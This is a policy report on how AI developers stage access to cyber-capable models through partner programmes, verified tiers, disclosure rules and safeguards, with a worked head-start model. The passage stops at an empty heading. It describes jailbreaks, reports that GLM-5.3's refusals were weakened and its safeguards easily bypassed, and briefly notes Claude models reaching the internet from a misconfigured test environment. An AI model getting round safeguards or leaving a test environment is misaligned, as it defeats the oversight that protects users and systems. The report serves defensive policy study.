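# Pre-release partner access, red-team exercises and bug bounties as ways to manage dual-use AI risk

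## Dual-use AI models and the choices before release

AI developers try to manage models whose skills serve attackers as well as defenders through pre-release partner programmes, red-team exercises and bug bounties. In a partner programme, a developer gives chosen organisations early access to a new model so that they can prepare defences before the public gets anything comparable. In a red-team exercise, the developer commissions people to spend a limited time looking for dangerous abilities in a model or ways past its protections. A bug bounty offers payment to outsiders who report a defined kind of failure.

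Partner programmes became widely known in April 2026, when Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, gave about 50 organisations access to a model called Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and withheld it from everyone else. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This capability is dual-use, meaning it can be used for both defence and attack, and computer security offers the clearest examples of such capabilities.

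### One skill, two uses

Suppose a model reads the source code of a program that checks whether a website is genuine, and finds a condition under which the check passes when it should fail. Such a flaw is a vulnerability if an attacker could use it. The model can write a patch, which may change only a few lines to correct the check, or an exploit, which is working code that uses the flaw to get a fake site accepted. Most of the work is the same for both: finding the faulty lines, determining which inputs reach them, and predicting what happens when they do.

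Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that runs on billions of devices. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker forge certificates, the digital credentials browsers use to verify a site's identity. The attacker could then have run a fake bank or email site that looked legitimate to visitors. The library's maintainers have since patched the flaw.

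Defenders, like attackers, need exploits. A working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how bad it is, and running it again after the repair is a good test of the patch. So the text a model produces often does not show whether it is helping an attacker or a defender.

### From discovery to installation

After a flaw is found, the next step is triage, which means checking whether the reported flaw is real, new and serious. In Anthropic's account of a flaw that Claude found in the Firefox browser, one researcher reproduced it on a separate machine running the latest version, and two colleagues then did the same. After these checks, the team filed a report with Mozilla, which makes Firefox, along with a patch that Claude had written and people had checked. By then, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser.

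The report goes privately to the software's maintainers, who write, test and release a fix. They usually also publish a notice, often with an identifier from the public Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Users then have to install the fix.

Each step from discovery to patch loses or delays some flaws. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic's public dashboard for its scans of open-source software showed 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of these and confirmed 6,009. Maintainers had received 5,087 reports, more than half of them without the outside check, and had patched 629. The patch count is low partly because many reports were recent and maintainers sometimes repair a flaw without announcing it. But Anthropic identifies human review as the bottleneck, and maintainers are also short of time. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026)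 quotes a message in which the open-source developer Jeremy Stanley wrote of "a seemingly unending deluge" of reports from researchers using language models.

A patch may protect nobody for a while after its release. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, gives the example of chips and their drivers. The chip maker sends its fix to the phone maker, which has to build it into its own update, and the phone's owner remains exposed until they download that update.

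### Ninety days of secrecy

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher tells a maintainer about a flaw privately and publishes it after an agreed time. Google's Project Zero did much to establish the customary limit of 90 days. The team had previously let vendors choose the date, but many fixes took more than six months and some never came (Google Project Zero, 2019, since updated). A fixed deadline gave vendors a reason to hurry. By July 2025, they had met it for 95.5% of the 2,131 flaws subject to the rule.

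From 2021, if the vendor shipped a fix within the 90 days, Project Zero withheld the technical details for another 30 so that users could update. But the patch itself can reveal the flaw. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed, and work out which input triggered the flaw. Releasing a patch therefore increases the risk to users until they install it. Project Zero regards a public change to source code as usually equivalent to disclosing the flaw, even when the change isn't labelled as a security fix.

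Language models have made it much faster to work backward from a patch to an exploit. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that Himanshu Anand, a security analyst, used a model to turn published patches for React, a common web framework, into a working exploit in half an hour. This used to take experienced people days.

Anand argues that keeping flaws secret until they are patched is also failing. When he reported a flaw that let shoppers check out without paying, he learned that he was the eleventh person to report it in six weeks. In another case, a researcher had agreed with Linux distributors to keep a flaw secret for five days, but other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it within hours. These are a few incidents that one analyst chose to support his argument, and they don't show how often this happens. But Google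 and Anthropic, which both see large numbers of flaws, also report that separate parties now find the same ones more often.

Google's Project Zero and Anthropic both changed their disclosure rules in November 2026. Project Zero will publish flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a fix exists, and will shorten this to 60 days from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028, according to Help Net Security's *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not* (2026). Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) allows 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting with those it reports from January 2027. Project Zero has dropped the extra month it used to wait after a patch, arguing that attackers can already read the patch and that the delay gives users a false sense of secrecy. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability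 disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* keeps a 30-day wait between the patch and full technical details, to give users time to install it. OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) leaves the company's disclosure timelines open-ended by default.

Vendors have objected to shorter deadlines, telling Project Zero that a sudden switch would expose unfixed flaws to attackers. The security researcher Marcus Hutchins warned, in ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, that maintainers would "burn out and give up". Anthropic's experience in the spring of 2026 is weak evidence against his warning. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took two weeks to patch on average, but maintainers had by then patched only 75 of the 530 they had received, so the average probably leaves out the slower patches.

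### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Developers can limit what a model does through measures called safeguards. They train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (smaller automatic filters that inspect inputs and outputs), monitor use over time, and check who holds an account. Diario de Cádiz's *Cinco capas de defensa* describes Anthropic's safeguards as working in stages, from usage rules and training through pre-launch tests to live detection and later monitoring, so that a failure in one layer need not make the whole system fail.

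A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. It may be just a cleverly worded prompt. Some jailbreaks work for one question and fail on the next. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of requests, which makes it far more serious, because someone who has it can carry out a whole project without finding a new jailbreak for each step. Jailbreaks differ from ordinary software vulnerabilities, and Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers technical flaws in the company's own websites and applications, treats them separately.

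Safeguards also get in the way of the people they are meant to help. A filter has access to a request and perhaps some of the conversation around it, but not to the user's purpose. Someone who wants to reproduce a known flaw to repair it types much the same words as someone who wants to break in, so a filter strict enough to stop the attacker will also stop the person making the repair.

OpenAI reported that its general model complied with 1.5% of a set of test requests typical of defenders' work, while a version restricted to approved users complied with 95% (TechRadar, *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*). In an earlier demonstration, OpenAI asked three versions of a model for a working exploit for a known flaw (The Decoder, *OpenAI opens GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security researchers*). The public version refused. The version for defensive work wrote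 and documented the code. The least restricted version also ran the attack against a test server and took it over. OpenAI said this last version was more permissive than the standard model but no more capable.

### The release options

Between keeping a model in the laboratory and giving it to everyone there are several intermediate steps. From the narrowest to the widest, the options are:

1. No release. Only the developer's own staff use the model.
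2. Government testers only. Public bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute examine the model, and nobody else outside gets it. Testing carries some risk of its own: CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* reports that Claude models reached the internet and other systems from a misconfigured test environment run by a contractor, after which Anthropic paused outside cyber testing of unreleased models for several weeks.
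3. Chosen partners. The developer picks organisations by name, as in Project Glasswing. OpenAI likewise began its GPT-6 Cyber model in November 2026 with a small number of approved customers, as Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported.
4. Verified users. Anyone who passes checks on identity and purpose meets fewer refusals, and there is no hand-picked list. OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals this way, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026).
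5. The public, with safeguards. Anyone can use the model, but the developer runs it and filters what it does.
6. Open weights. The developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers that make it work, and anyone can download and run it.

A developer can use more than one of these at once because it releases a model together with a set of safeguards. For instance, Claude Mythos 5 is the same model as Claude Fable 5 with some of the safeguards lifted.

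The last option in the list, releasing open weights, differs most from the others. With every other option, the model stays on computers that the developer controls or has arranged, so the developer can close an account, tighten a filter or switch the model off. Governments can also press for such steps. In June 2026 the US government had a model withdrawn that was already in use, as the newsletter *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported. A developer cannot switch off a model with open weights, because the copies are on other people's machines. The owners of those machines can also alter the safeguards that the developer trained into the model. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, describes how Anthropic's researchers weakened the refusals of GLM-5.3, a model that the Chinese company Z.ai published in August 2026, while it continued to perform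 most of its normal tasks.

Even with a hosted model, a developer cannot fully reverse a decision to grant access. It can stop future use by closing an account, but it cannot recall an exploit that the account's owner has already saved or make anyone forget a flaw.

### Three separate questions

People who disagree about whether a model is safe to release may be arguing about what it can do, whether its safeguards hold, or whether the world is ready for it. They can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

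A test that Anthropic ran on Claude Opus 5.5, reported in Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), shows that safeguards can block cyber operations a model is able to carry out. The model attempted ten simulated operations, five times each. The public safeguards blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under the settings for verified defenders, four attempts succeeded. Under those for authorised attack testing, 34 did, about the same share as the 67.6% that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives for the model with no safeguards. The public result alone would not reveal this ability, which anyone who found a way round the blocks could use.

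Models with similar abilities can also have different safeguards. On a test of building exploits against the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. But Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison is not neutral, though the gap is wide.

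Readiness depends on how many serious flaws remain in common software, how fast maintainers can repair them, and how many hospitals and water companies install the repairs. It can change while the model stays the same. It also depends on other developers, because one company's safeguards cannot protect an unpatched server from another company's model. Anthropic's reasons for holding back Mythos Preview in May 2026 involved both safeguards and readiness. It wrote that no company yet had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It also expected other companies to build equally capable models before long, and important software still needed repair before then.

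## What a pre-release partner programme is

A pre-release partner programme must give partners access before the public has comparable access, and its purpose must be to prepare defences. Publishing a model does not always give the public comparable access, because the developer can keep the model's most dangerous skill behind a filter. The purpose is part of the definition because developers also show unreleased models to outsiders for other reasons, such as finding faults in the product.

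To describe a particular programme, one has to know:

- who selects the partners, and what kind of organisation gets in
- which version of the model they receive, and which safeguards the developer has lifted
- what they may use it for, and how the developer checks
- who pays
- what the partners and the developer must share
- how the programme ends

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to organisations it had chosen. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* lists eleven outside launch partners. Google, Microsoft, Apple and Amazon Web Services make operating systems or run cloud services. NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco make chips and network equipment, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks sell security products, and the Linux Foundation supports open-source projects. Many other companies depend on what these ten produce, so when one of the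 ten fixes a flaw, its customers benefit too. The eleventh partner, JPMorganChase, is a bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access.

Partners could use the model on their own software and on open-source projects. MeriTalk, which covers US government technology, reported that Anthropic expected partners to look for vulnerabilities, secure laptops and other devices, test compiled programs without the source code, and carry out penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system). Attackers need the same skills, except perhaps for securing devices.

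Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. It priced the model at $25 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $125 per million output tokens, so the full $100 million in credits would buy 800 billion output tokens. The credits are a discount on Anthropic's own service, so only the $4 million in donations could pay people to review bug reports.

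Partners were to exchange information and good practice "to the extent they're able", so a company could keep its own flaws private. Anthropic promised to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and which flaws partners had fixed.

Anthropic set no end date. According to MeriTalk, it did not intend to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped eventually to let customers use models of the same class at scale. To do so, it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs, and it planned to introduce some of them first with a less risky model.

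On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it chose them because of the damage an attack could do. The company estimated that, for most partners, a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people. The new group included power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware organisations, and each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

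Ranking organisations by how many people are downstream of them favours suppliers over users. A firm whose software runs in hundreds of hospitals ranks far above any one of those hospitals, even though each hospital still has to install the firm's patches.

### From a partner list to tiers

A week after the expansion, Anthropic released its next model in two forms. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, which passed some high-risk cybersecurity and biology requests to an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. Glasswing participants could upgrade to Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer blocks. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that Dianne Penn, who runs product management for Anthropic's research, said the company was being deliberately conservative, so Fable 5 would turn away some legitimate security work. A US government directive soon suspended access to both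 models temporarily.

In August Anthropic began offering some of the benefits of Mythos 5 without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic reasoned in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that the riskiest situation is when a user can prompt and steer the model directly. So a business customer could have Mythos 5 scan its code and receive a list of flaws, each with a severity rating and a suggested patch, but could not ask for an exploit. Security companies could build the model into their own products in a similar way. This lowers the risk without removing it, because a precise description of an unpatched flaw is also useful to an attacker. The arrangement depends on customers scanning only code they own.

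Anthropic also announced $35 million in credits for groups that secure open-source software, and promised to widen its Cyber Verification Program. Under this separate scheme, security professionals who passed checks faced fewer blocks on Anthropic's less powerful Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October, Anthropic extended the scheme to the Mythos models and replaced its single level of access with three, which Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out as follows:

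| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attack tests on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Users per organisation | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
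| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None; Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

An individual applying for Defense Access shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation vouches for its own security practices, such as replacing its access keys at least every seven days. For Red Team Access, it must also run background checks, use devices it controls and supply evidence of experience. For a penetration testing firm, that evidence can be as little as one recent credit in the CVE catalogue, although Anthropic doesn't guarantee approval.

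Some uses are prohibited at every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic normally keeps users' data to look for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems, so a security firm that wants to use the model for clients has to apply again. Those clients may see only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

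Anthropic said in August that it was still adding protectors of critical infrastructure to Glasswing, in collaboration with the US government.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak

OpenAI started two months before Anthropic and with the opposite concern, that the filters on its new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, were likely to interrupt honest security work. To reduce those interruptions, it opened Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, with $10 million in credits. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes checking the person as well as the prompt. Researchers who needed an even more permissive model could express interest in an invitation-only level.

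In April OpenAI added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a variant with fewer restrictions, for users at the highest level of verification. In May it released GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. There were then three levels of access: the ordinary model, the same model with more precise filters for verified defenders, and the Cyber variant for work such as penetration testing. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) says that safeguards still blocked even verified defenders from stealing credentials, deploying malware and exploiting other people's systems.

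On 10 August OpenAI reorganised access into two tiers of a wider security programme called Daybreak. Daybreak Blue offers general models, initially GPT-5.6 Sol, without the filters that screen cybersecurity requests. Daybreak Red offers models OpenAI trained specially for security work, initially GPT-5.6-Cyber.

Removing the filters made little difference on the hardest requests. OpenAI tested its models on requests for things like chains of exploits and ways round a login. The Blue version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed only 2.0% of them, hardly more than the public version, according to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). The model had learned in training to refuse such requests, and it kept refusing them without the filters. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed nearly all the requests, and its predecessor GPT-5.5-Cyber completed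 57.3%. "Lifting safeguards" can therefore mean removing filters or training the model to refuse less, and a partner who gets only one of these may still be blocked. The test did not cover reviewing code or analysing malware, so these figures are little guide to Blue's value for that work.

One of OpenAI's examples also suggests how far the limits moved between May and August. The prompt asked for a Mac tool that would get past the system's password store and decrypt the cookies saved by Chrome. GPT-5.5-Cyber refused and GPT-5.6-Cyber helped. Both an authorised tester and someone stealing accounts could want such a tool.

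OpenAI controls Daybreak through identity checks, monitoring, limits on approved use and legal declarations. Since September, individual members have also had to use hardware security keys. OpenAI acknowledges in its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that these measures won't prevent all misuse. It has also let security and consulting firms, including Cisco, CrowdStrike, IBM and Accenture, build the models into what they sell (Axios, *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model*, 2026).

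GPT-6 Cyber followed in November, first for a few customers, and OpenAI planned to extend it to everyone in Red over the next few weeks. Shao reported that, in the same announcement, OpenAI also widened early testing of its general model, GPT-6 Astra, for defensive work through Blue.

### The argument over the short list

OpenAI objected to AI companies deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves. When it launched GPT-5.4-Cyber, about a week into Glasswing, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*. His point was that every team has systems to secure, including teams too small or obscure for anyone to put on a list.

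Anthropic kept its list of partners short because it did not yet trust its safeguards. Without reliable safeguards, the remaining protection was knowing who held the model and how well they guarded it. Anthropic also estimated that many rivals would catch up in 6 to 12 months. With so little time, it made sense to start with the code whose failure would hurt the most people.

Anthropic wrote in the same announcement that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so it was not defending a short list as a permanent arrangement. OpenAI was less open in practice than Matin's remark suggests. It limited first access to GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers, and did much the same with later Cyber models. By October both companies had an application form, identity checks and access tiers.

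Part of the disagreement was probably about the models rather than the principle. In August OpenAI rated GPT-5.6-Cyber "High" for cyber capability, one step below "Critical" on its own scale. Axios reported that OpenAI delayed the release of its forthcoming Astra model after it reached the critical level in safety testing. So OpenAI also held back when it believed a model was as dangerous as Anthropic considered Mythos Preview to be.

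### What Google and Microsoft offer

In a July pilot, Google DeepMind (2026) offered a small security model, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, only to governments and trusted partners. In September, Google expanded the pilot into the Fairwind Program, with a newer model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, and more than 650 partners. They use the model with CodeMender, a Google tool that finds flaws, then writes and checks fixes. In *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, Flynn (2026), Google's vice president for security and privacy, prioritises governments, operators of critical infrastructure and makers of widely used software, and refers to an "adaptation window" before attackers can exploit new capabilities.

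The conditions resemble Anthropic's. Google investigates an applicant's security history and record of ethical conduct. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* requires partners to limit access to their own security staff and track what those staff do, and it bars them from sharing or reselling the model. Permitted work includes simulating attacks, analysing malware and reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code).

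A month later, Google used Fairwind to introduce its new general model, Gemini 4 Argon, in one of the clearest examples of a pre-release partner programme. Fairwind defenders and Google's own teams were to get Argon first, without cyber guardrails. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that paying developers and subscribers to Google's most expensive plan would get it next, with guardrails that Google was still adjusting.

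Microsoft's scheme is narrower and does not loosen safeguards. Its model MAI-Cyber-1-Flash works only inside MDASH, a Microsoft system that scans code with many AI agents, and only for customers whom Microsoft has reviewed. Microsoft's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026) says that the company chose cautious safeguards that may intervene even when a user has a legitimate purpose. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, the model scored zero in all three categories. That could reflect refusals as well as lack of skill, since Microsoft ran the test after safety training. *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* (Suleyman and Gallot, 2026) describes a version of MDASH that sends about the hardest tenth of its tasks to a larger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.4. It adds that customers can audit what MDASH does and that the system runs code in isolated environments without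 internet access.

Only approved customers can use this defensive product, which gives them a better scanner. Microsoft doesn't present their access as a period of preparation before it releases the same abilities to the public.

Google and Microsoft also receive rivals' models. Both were launch partners in Glasswing, and Microsoft (2026) thanked Anthropic for early access that would help it strengthen protections for customers. Microsoft also joined OpenAI's Trusted Access. The Decoder reported that, in exchange, Microsoft committed its security team to protecting OpenAI's models, infrastructure and shared customers. Access can therefore be part of a trade between companies that has no obvious price.

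### Beta tests, researcher access and government testing

In a pre-release partner programme, outsiders use a model before its general release to find flaws in their own systems. This differs from a beta test, in which outsiders try an unfinished product and report its faults so that the developer can fix them. If everybody got the model on the same day, hospitals and banks would have more unpatched flaws when attackers first got it.

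Real programmes mix the two. Google used early testers' feedback to adjust Argon's guardrails, and OpenAI gave some customers GPT-5.6-Cyber before its launch and quoted their praise in the announcement. Such programmes still count as long as the partners are also repairing things.

Under researcher access, academics or independent experts study the model itself. They might test it for bias or for ways round its safeguards, and they need freedom to probe it and publish, whereas a partner repairing a payment system mostly needs a working model and permission to keep its work confidential. Government testing also examines the model, usually to judge how dangerous it is before release. Google took part in the US government's voluntary process for such access while preparing Argon, so the same unreleased model was used for government testing and partner work at the same time. A government agency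 can also be an ordinary partner when it uses a model to secure its own networks.

### The GPT-2 precedent

OpenAI had released a model in stages seven years earlier. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion parameters, but published only a much smaller version. The company feared people would use the full model to produce fake news, impersonate others and write spam. It published larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

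Meanwhile, OpenAI gave the larger models to a few research groups. A centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists might use them, and researchers at Cornell studied whether people found the generated text credible. Others worked on bias and on detecting machine-written text.

This was a staged release combined with researcher access. The delay gave people time to study the model and build detectors, but no partner could patch the weakness it exploited, which was ordinary readers' readiness to believe what they read. OpenAI was also publishing the weights, so it could not reverse any stage, whereas Anthropic in 2026 could still close a partner's account.

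A developer cannot control when others release a model similar to its own. GPT-2 showed this difficulty, which later programmes share. In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full model, two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy, which they had rebuilt from OpenAI's description with about $50,000 worth of computing.

### Cases at the edge of the definition

A partner programme can be "pre-release" even if the developer never releases the model itself. The best-known programme of this kind gives partners access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic never meant to release. Partners are preparing for a capability, and attackers can use any model that has it, so the pre-release period lasts until the public can use a model with similar skill at finding and exploiting flaws, from Anthropic or anyone else. By that standard, the period may have ended, at least in part, when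 Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in August, since it came close to Mythos Preview on one test of browser exploits. However, one test is weak evidence that the two models are comparable overall.

GPT-5.5-Cyber is harder to classify, but it is better described as verified-user access that began with a hand-picked group. The public already had GPT-5.5, which was about as capable but refused more requests. OpenAI expected to admit more verified users as its checks on identity and purpose improved, but it set no date for giving everyone the permissive version. GPT-6 Cyber is closer to a partner programme, at least during its first weeks. Shao reported that it outperformed GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks, so its first customers had some capability that was not on general sale. Even so, the next in line for access were other approved customers.

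Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were one model, restricted as Mythos and public as Fable. From June, anyone could use Fable 5 to write ordinary software, so Glasswing partners had no early access to that ability. They did have early access to the model's abilities in dual-use security work, which Fable 5 blocked. Whether a programme counts as pre-release therefore has to be decided separately for each capability. The answer can also change without a new model. From October, individuals could apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program, and that route was verified-user access, regardless of what remained of the original partner list.

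While Mythos Preview was available only through Glasswing, an outsider who wanted it had to steal the model or get into a partner's account. After June, an outsider who found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5's cyber safeguards would have had much of what the partners had.

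## The argument that defenders need a head start

A developer that gives a powerful model to chosen defenders first expects attackers to get an equal one before long, and hopes that defenders will have repaired the most important software by then. The head start is the time between defenders getting a capability and attackers getting an equal one from any source. The argument for creating one deliberately has five premises:

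1. Attackers will soon get the capability anyway, whatever one developer does.
2. With early access, defenders can repair software before attackers catch up.
3. The partners' software is the software that matters most.
4. During the head start, outsiders get neither the model nor the partners' findings.
5. The delay costs everyone else less than it saves.

The argument applies only when attackers are behind, but not far behind. If they already have an equal model, early access gives defenders no head start, and if they were never going to catch up, the developer could withhold the model permanently.

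### Differential access

Policy researchers use the term "differential access" for the general strategy of shaping who can use a powerful AI security tool so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. A developer following this strategy assesses how much harm a capability could do, as it would when designing safeguards, but also considers which defenders could use the capability safely and how to get it to them.

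The developer first rates the model's skills on a scale from a technical non-expert to a well-resourced state, and classifies the model by its highest score in any area. A model with an apprentice's skill at one task and a state's skill at another counts as state-level. The developer can give everyone access to low-risk skills, even through open weights. For riskier skills, it sets up tiers of access that give verified users more freedom. It limits the most dangerous skills to a handful of defenders, which is roughly what Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

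Even the strictest option gives some defenders access. Without any access, defenders would be unprepared for a hostile state that stole the model or built its own. Advocates call this danger an "offensive overhang".

The developer chooses defenders by considering how securely and competently they could use the model and how much depends on them. Makers of operating systems rank high on both. A water company may matter a great deal but have nobody who can run the model. Independent researchers can run it, but they are numerous and hard to oversee, so they would be among the first to lose access if a model's abilities rose sharply.

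Advocates have also suggested that developers agree on standard terms, such as a 90-day window in which major software makers use a new model to search their own systems for flaws. They mention coordinated disclosure as a possible template, but its 90 days begin only after someone has found a flaw and reported it to the people who can fix it. Partners with a new model would also have to find and check the flaws within their 90 days.

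### How long the head start lasted

Anthropic forecast that rivals would catch up within 6 to 12 months and warned that they might release their models without safeguards against misuse. A sceptic could answer that AI developers are predicting the result of their own race, and that they could slow down. That is a reason for governments or the industry to act together, but it is less useful to a single developer that already has the model, because withholding it would not stop others from building one.

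A close rival appeared much sooner than one might expect from the forecast. In a test by Britain's AI Security Institute, a model attempts a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network. No model had completed it before Mythos Preview, which succeeded in 3 of 10 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*, and the public had a version of it by 7 May. Ten runs each are too few to rank the two models or to rule out a large difference between them. Axios also quoted an unnamed source who put the restricted version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, roughly level with Mythos.

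The length of the head start depends on which public model ends it and when a partner joined. The first group's access became public on 7 April, and Anthropic announced the second group on 2 June.

| Model that ends the head start | First partners | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, public by 7 May | 30 days at most | None |
| Claude Fable 5, public on 9 June | 63 days | 7 days at most |
| GLM-5.3, weights published in August | 116 to 146 days | 60 to 90 days at most |

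Partners who had Mythos Preview before the announcement got a slightly longer head start. Organisations in the second group got a shorter one if they needed time to meet Anthropic's security requirements.

The 63 days to Fable 5 are a reasonable middle estimate of the first partners' head start, but the true figure depends on the attacker. Fable 5 and the public version of GPT-5.5 had safeguards against dangerous security work. Attackers who could get round them had a comparable model within one or two months. The others had to wait for GLM-5.3, which was weakly protected, though only one close test result suggests it was comparable. States with good programmes of their own may never have been behind.

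### Days to repair and days to attack

Attackers have to wait for an equal model before they can find a flaw and build an exploit, so defenders finish in time if:

days to find + triage + patch + install ≤ head start + attacker's days to find and exploit

In a hypothetical example, a partner takes 5 days to find a flaw, 5 to triage it and 20 to patch it, and users take up to 30 more to install the patch, for a total of 60 days. If the partner gets the model 60 days before an attacker who needs 10 days to prepare an attack, all users are protected 10 days before the attacker is ready. If both get the model on the same day, the attacker is ready on day 10, and the slowest users are exposed for 50 days.

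Now suppose that the model produces 600 candidate flaws by day 5, and the partner's reviewers can check 12 a day. Most flaws now wait in a queue:

| Invented figures, in days | A single flaw | 300th in the queue | 600th in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Triage, including waiting | 5 | 25 | 50 |
| Patch | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Install | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Total for defenders | 60 | 80 | 105 |
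| Head start plus attacker's time | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Days to spare | 10 | −10 | −35 |

Reviewers can finish checking only 180 of the 600 flaws within 15 days, so only those meet the deadline. If the model found all 600 in 2 days instead of 5, reviewers could check another 36 in time. If the partner hired enough people to check 24 a day, they could check another 180. The developer could get the same gain by holding the model back for 15 more days. The example also optimistically assumes that the partner can patch every confirmed flaw immediately.

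Reviewers can start with the flaws that look most serious, but identifying those takes some checking. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) divides the cost of a repair into generating candidate flaws, checking them, proving their impact, preparing a fix, and the maintainer's own review and release. Language models have made generating candidates cheap. The cost of checking is the number of candidates multiplied by the hours each one takes and the reviewer's hourly cost. So if a model produces twice as many candidates but the share that are real halves, reviewers do double the work to find the same number of real flaws.

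Volunteers have even less capacity. The PHP Foundation's *A guide for PHP project maintainers* (2026) includes a sample reply that spare-time maintainers can use to ask for up to two weeks to make a first assessment. The full two weeks would take up 14 of the 15 days that the example allows for triage.

The best reply is that the model can shorten the other steps too. It can supply a working demonstration of the flaw, a draft patch and a test. Pesoli and colleagues expect evidence tied to how a program behaves to reduce the hours people spend on each report. Anthropic says many Glasswing partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches by June, though checking and patching remained the bottleneck.

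Delays in installing patches cause a separate problem, because an attacker can work backward from a public patch without having the new model. In the example, the patch for the single flaw comes out on day 30. If an attacker with an older model needs 2 days to turn it into an exploit, users who install the patch on day 60 are exposed for 28 days, even though the head start has not ended. Early access therefore protects people best when the partner can install its own patches, as a cloud company can on its servers.

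The PHP2Shell flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites, show how long the whole sequence can take. Calif, a Californian security firm, found the two flaws in August 2026 with the help of an AI model, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, and the PHP project released the fix on 21 October. Four weeks later, more than half of the exposed servers still lacked it, according to a count by the internet-scanning company Censys reported in Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026). By then, at least 80 days had passed since the discovery, so a 63-day head start would already have ended.

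### The Oracle's Gambit

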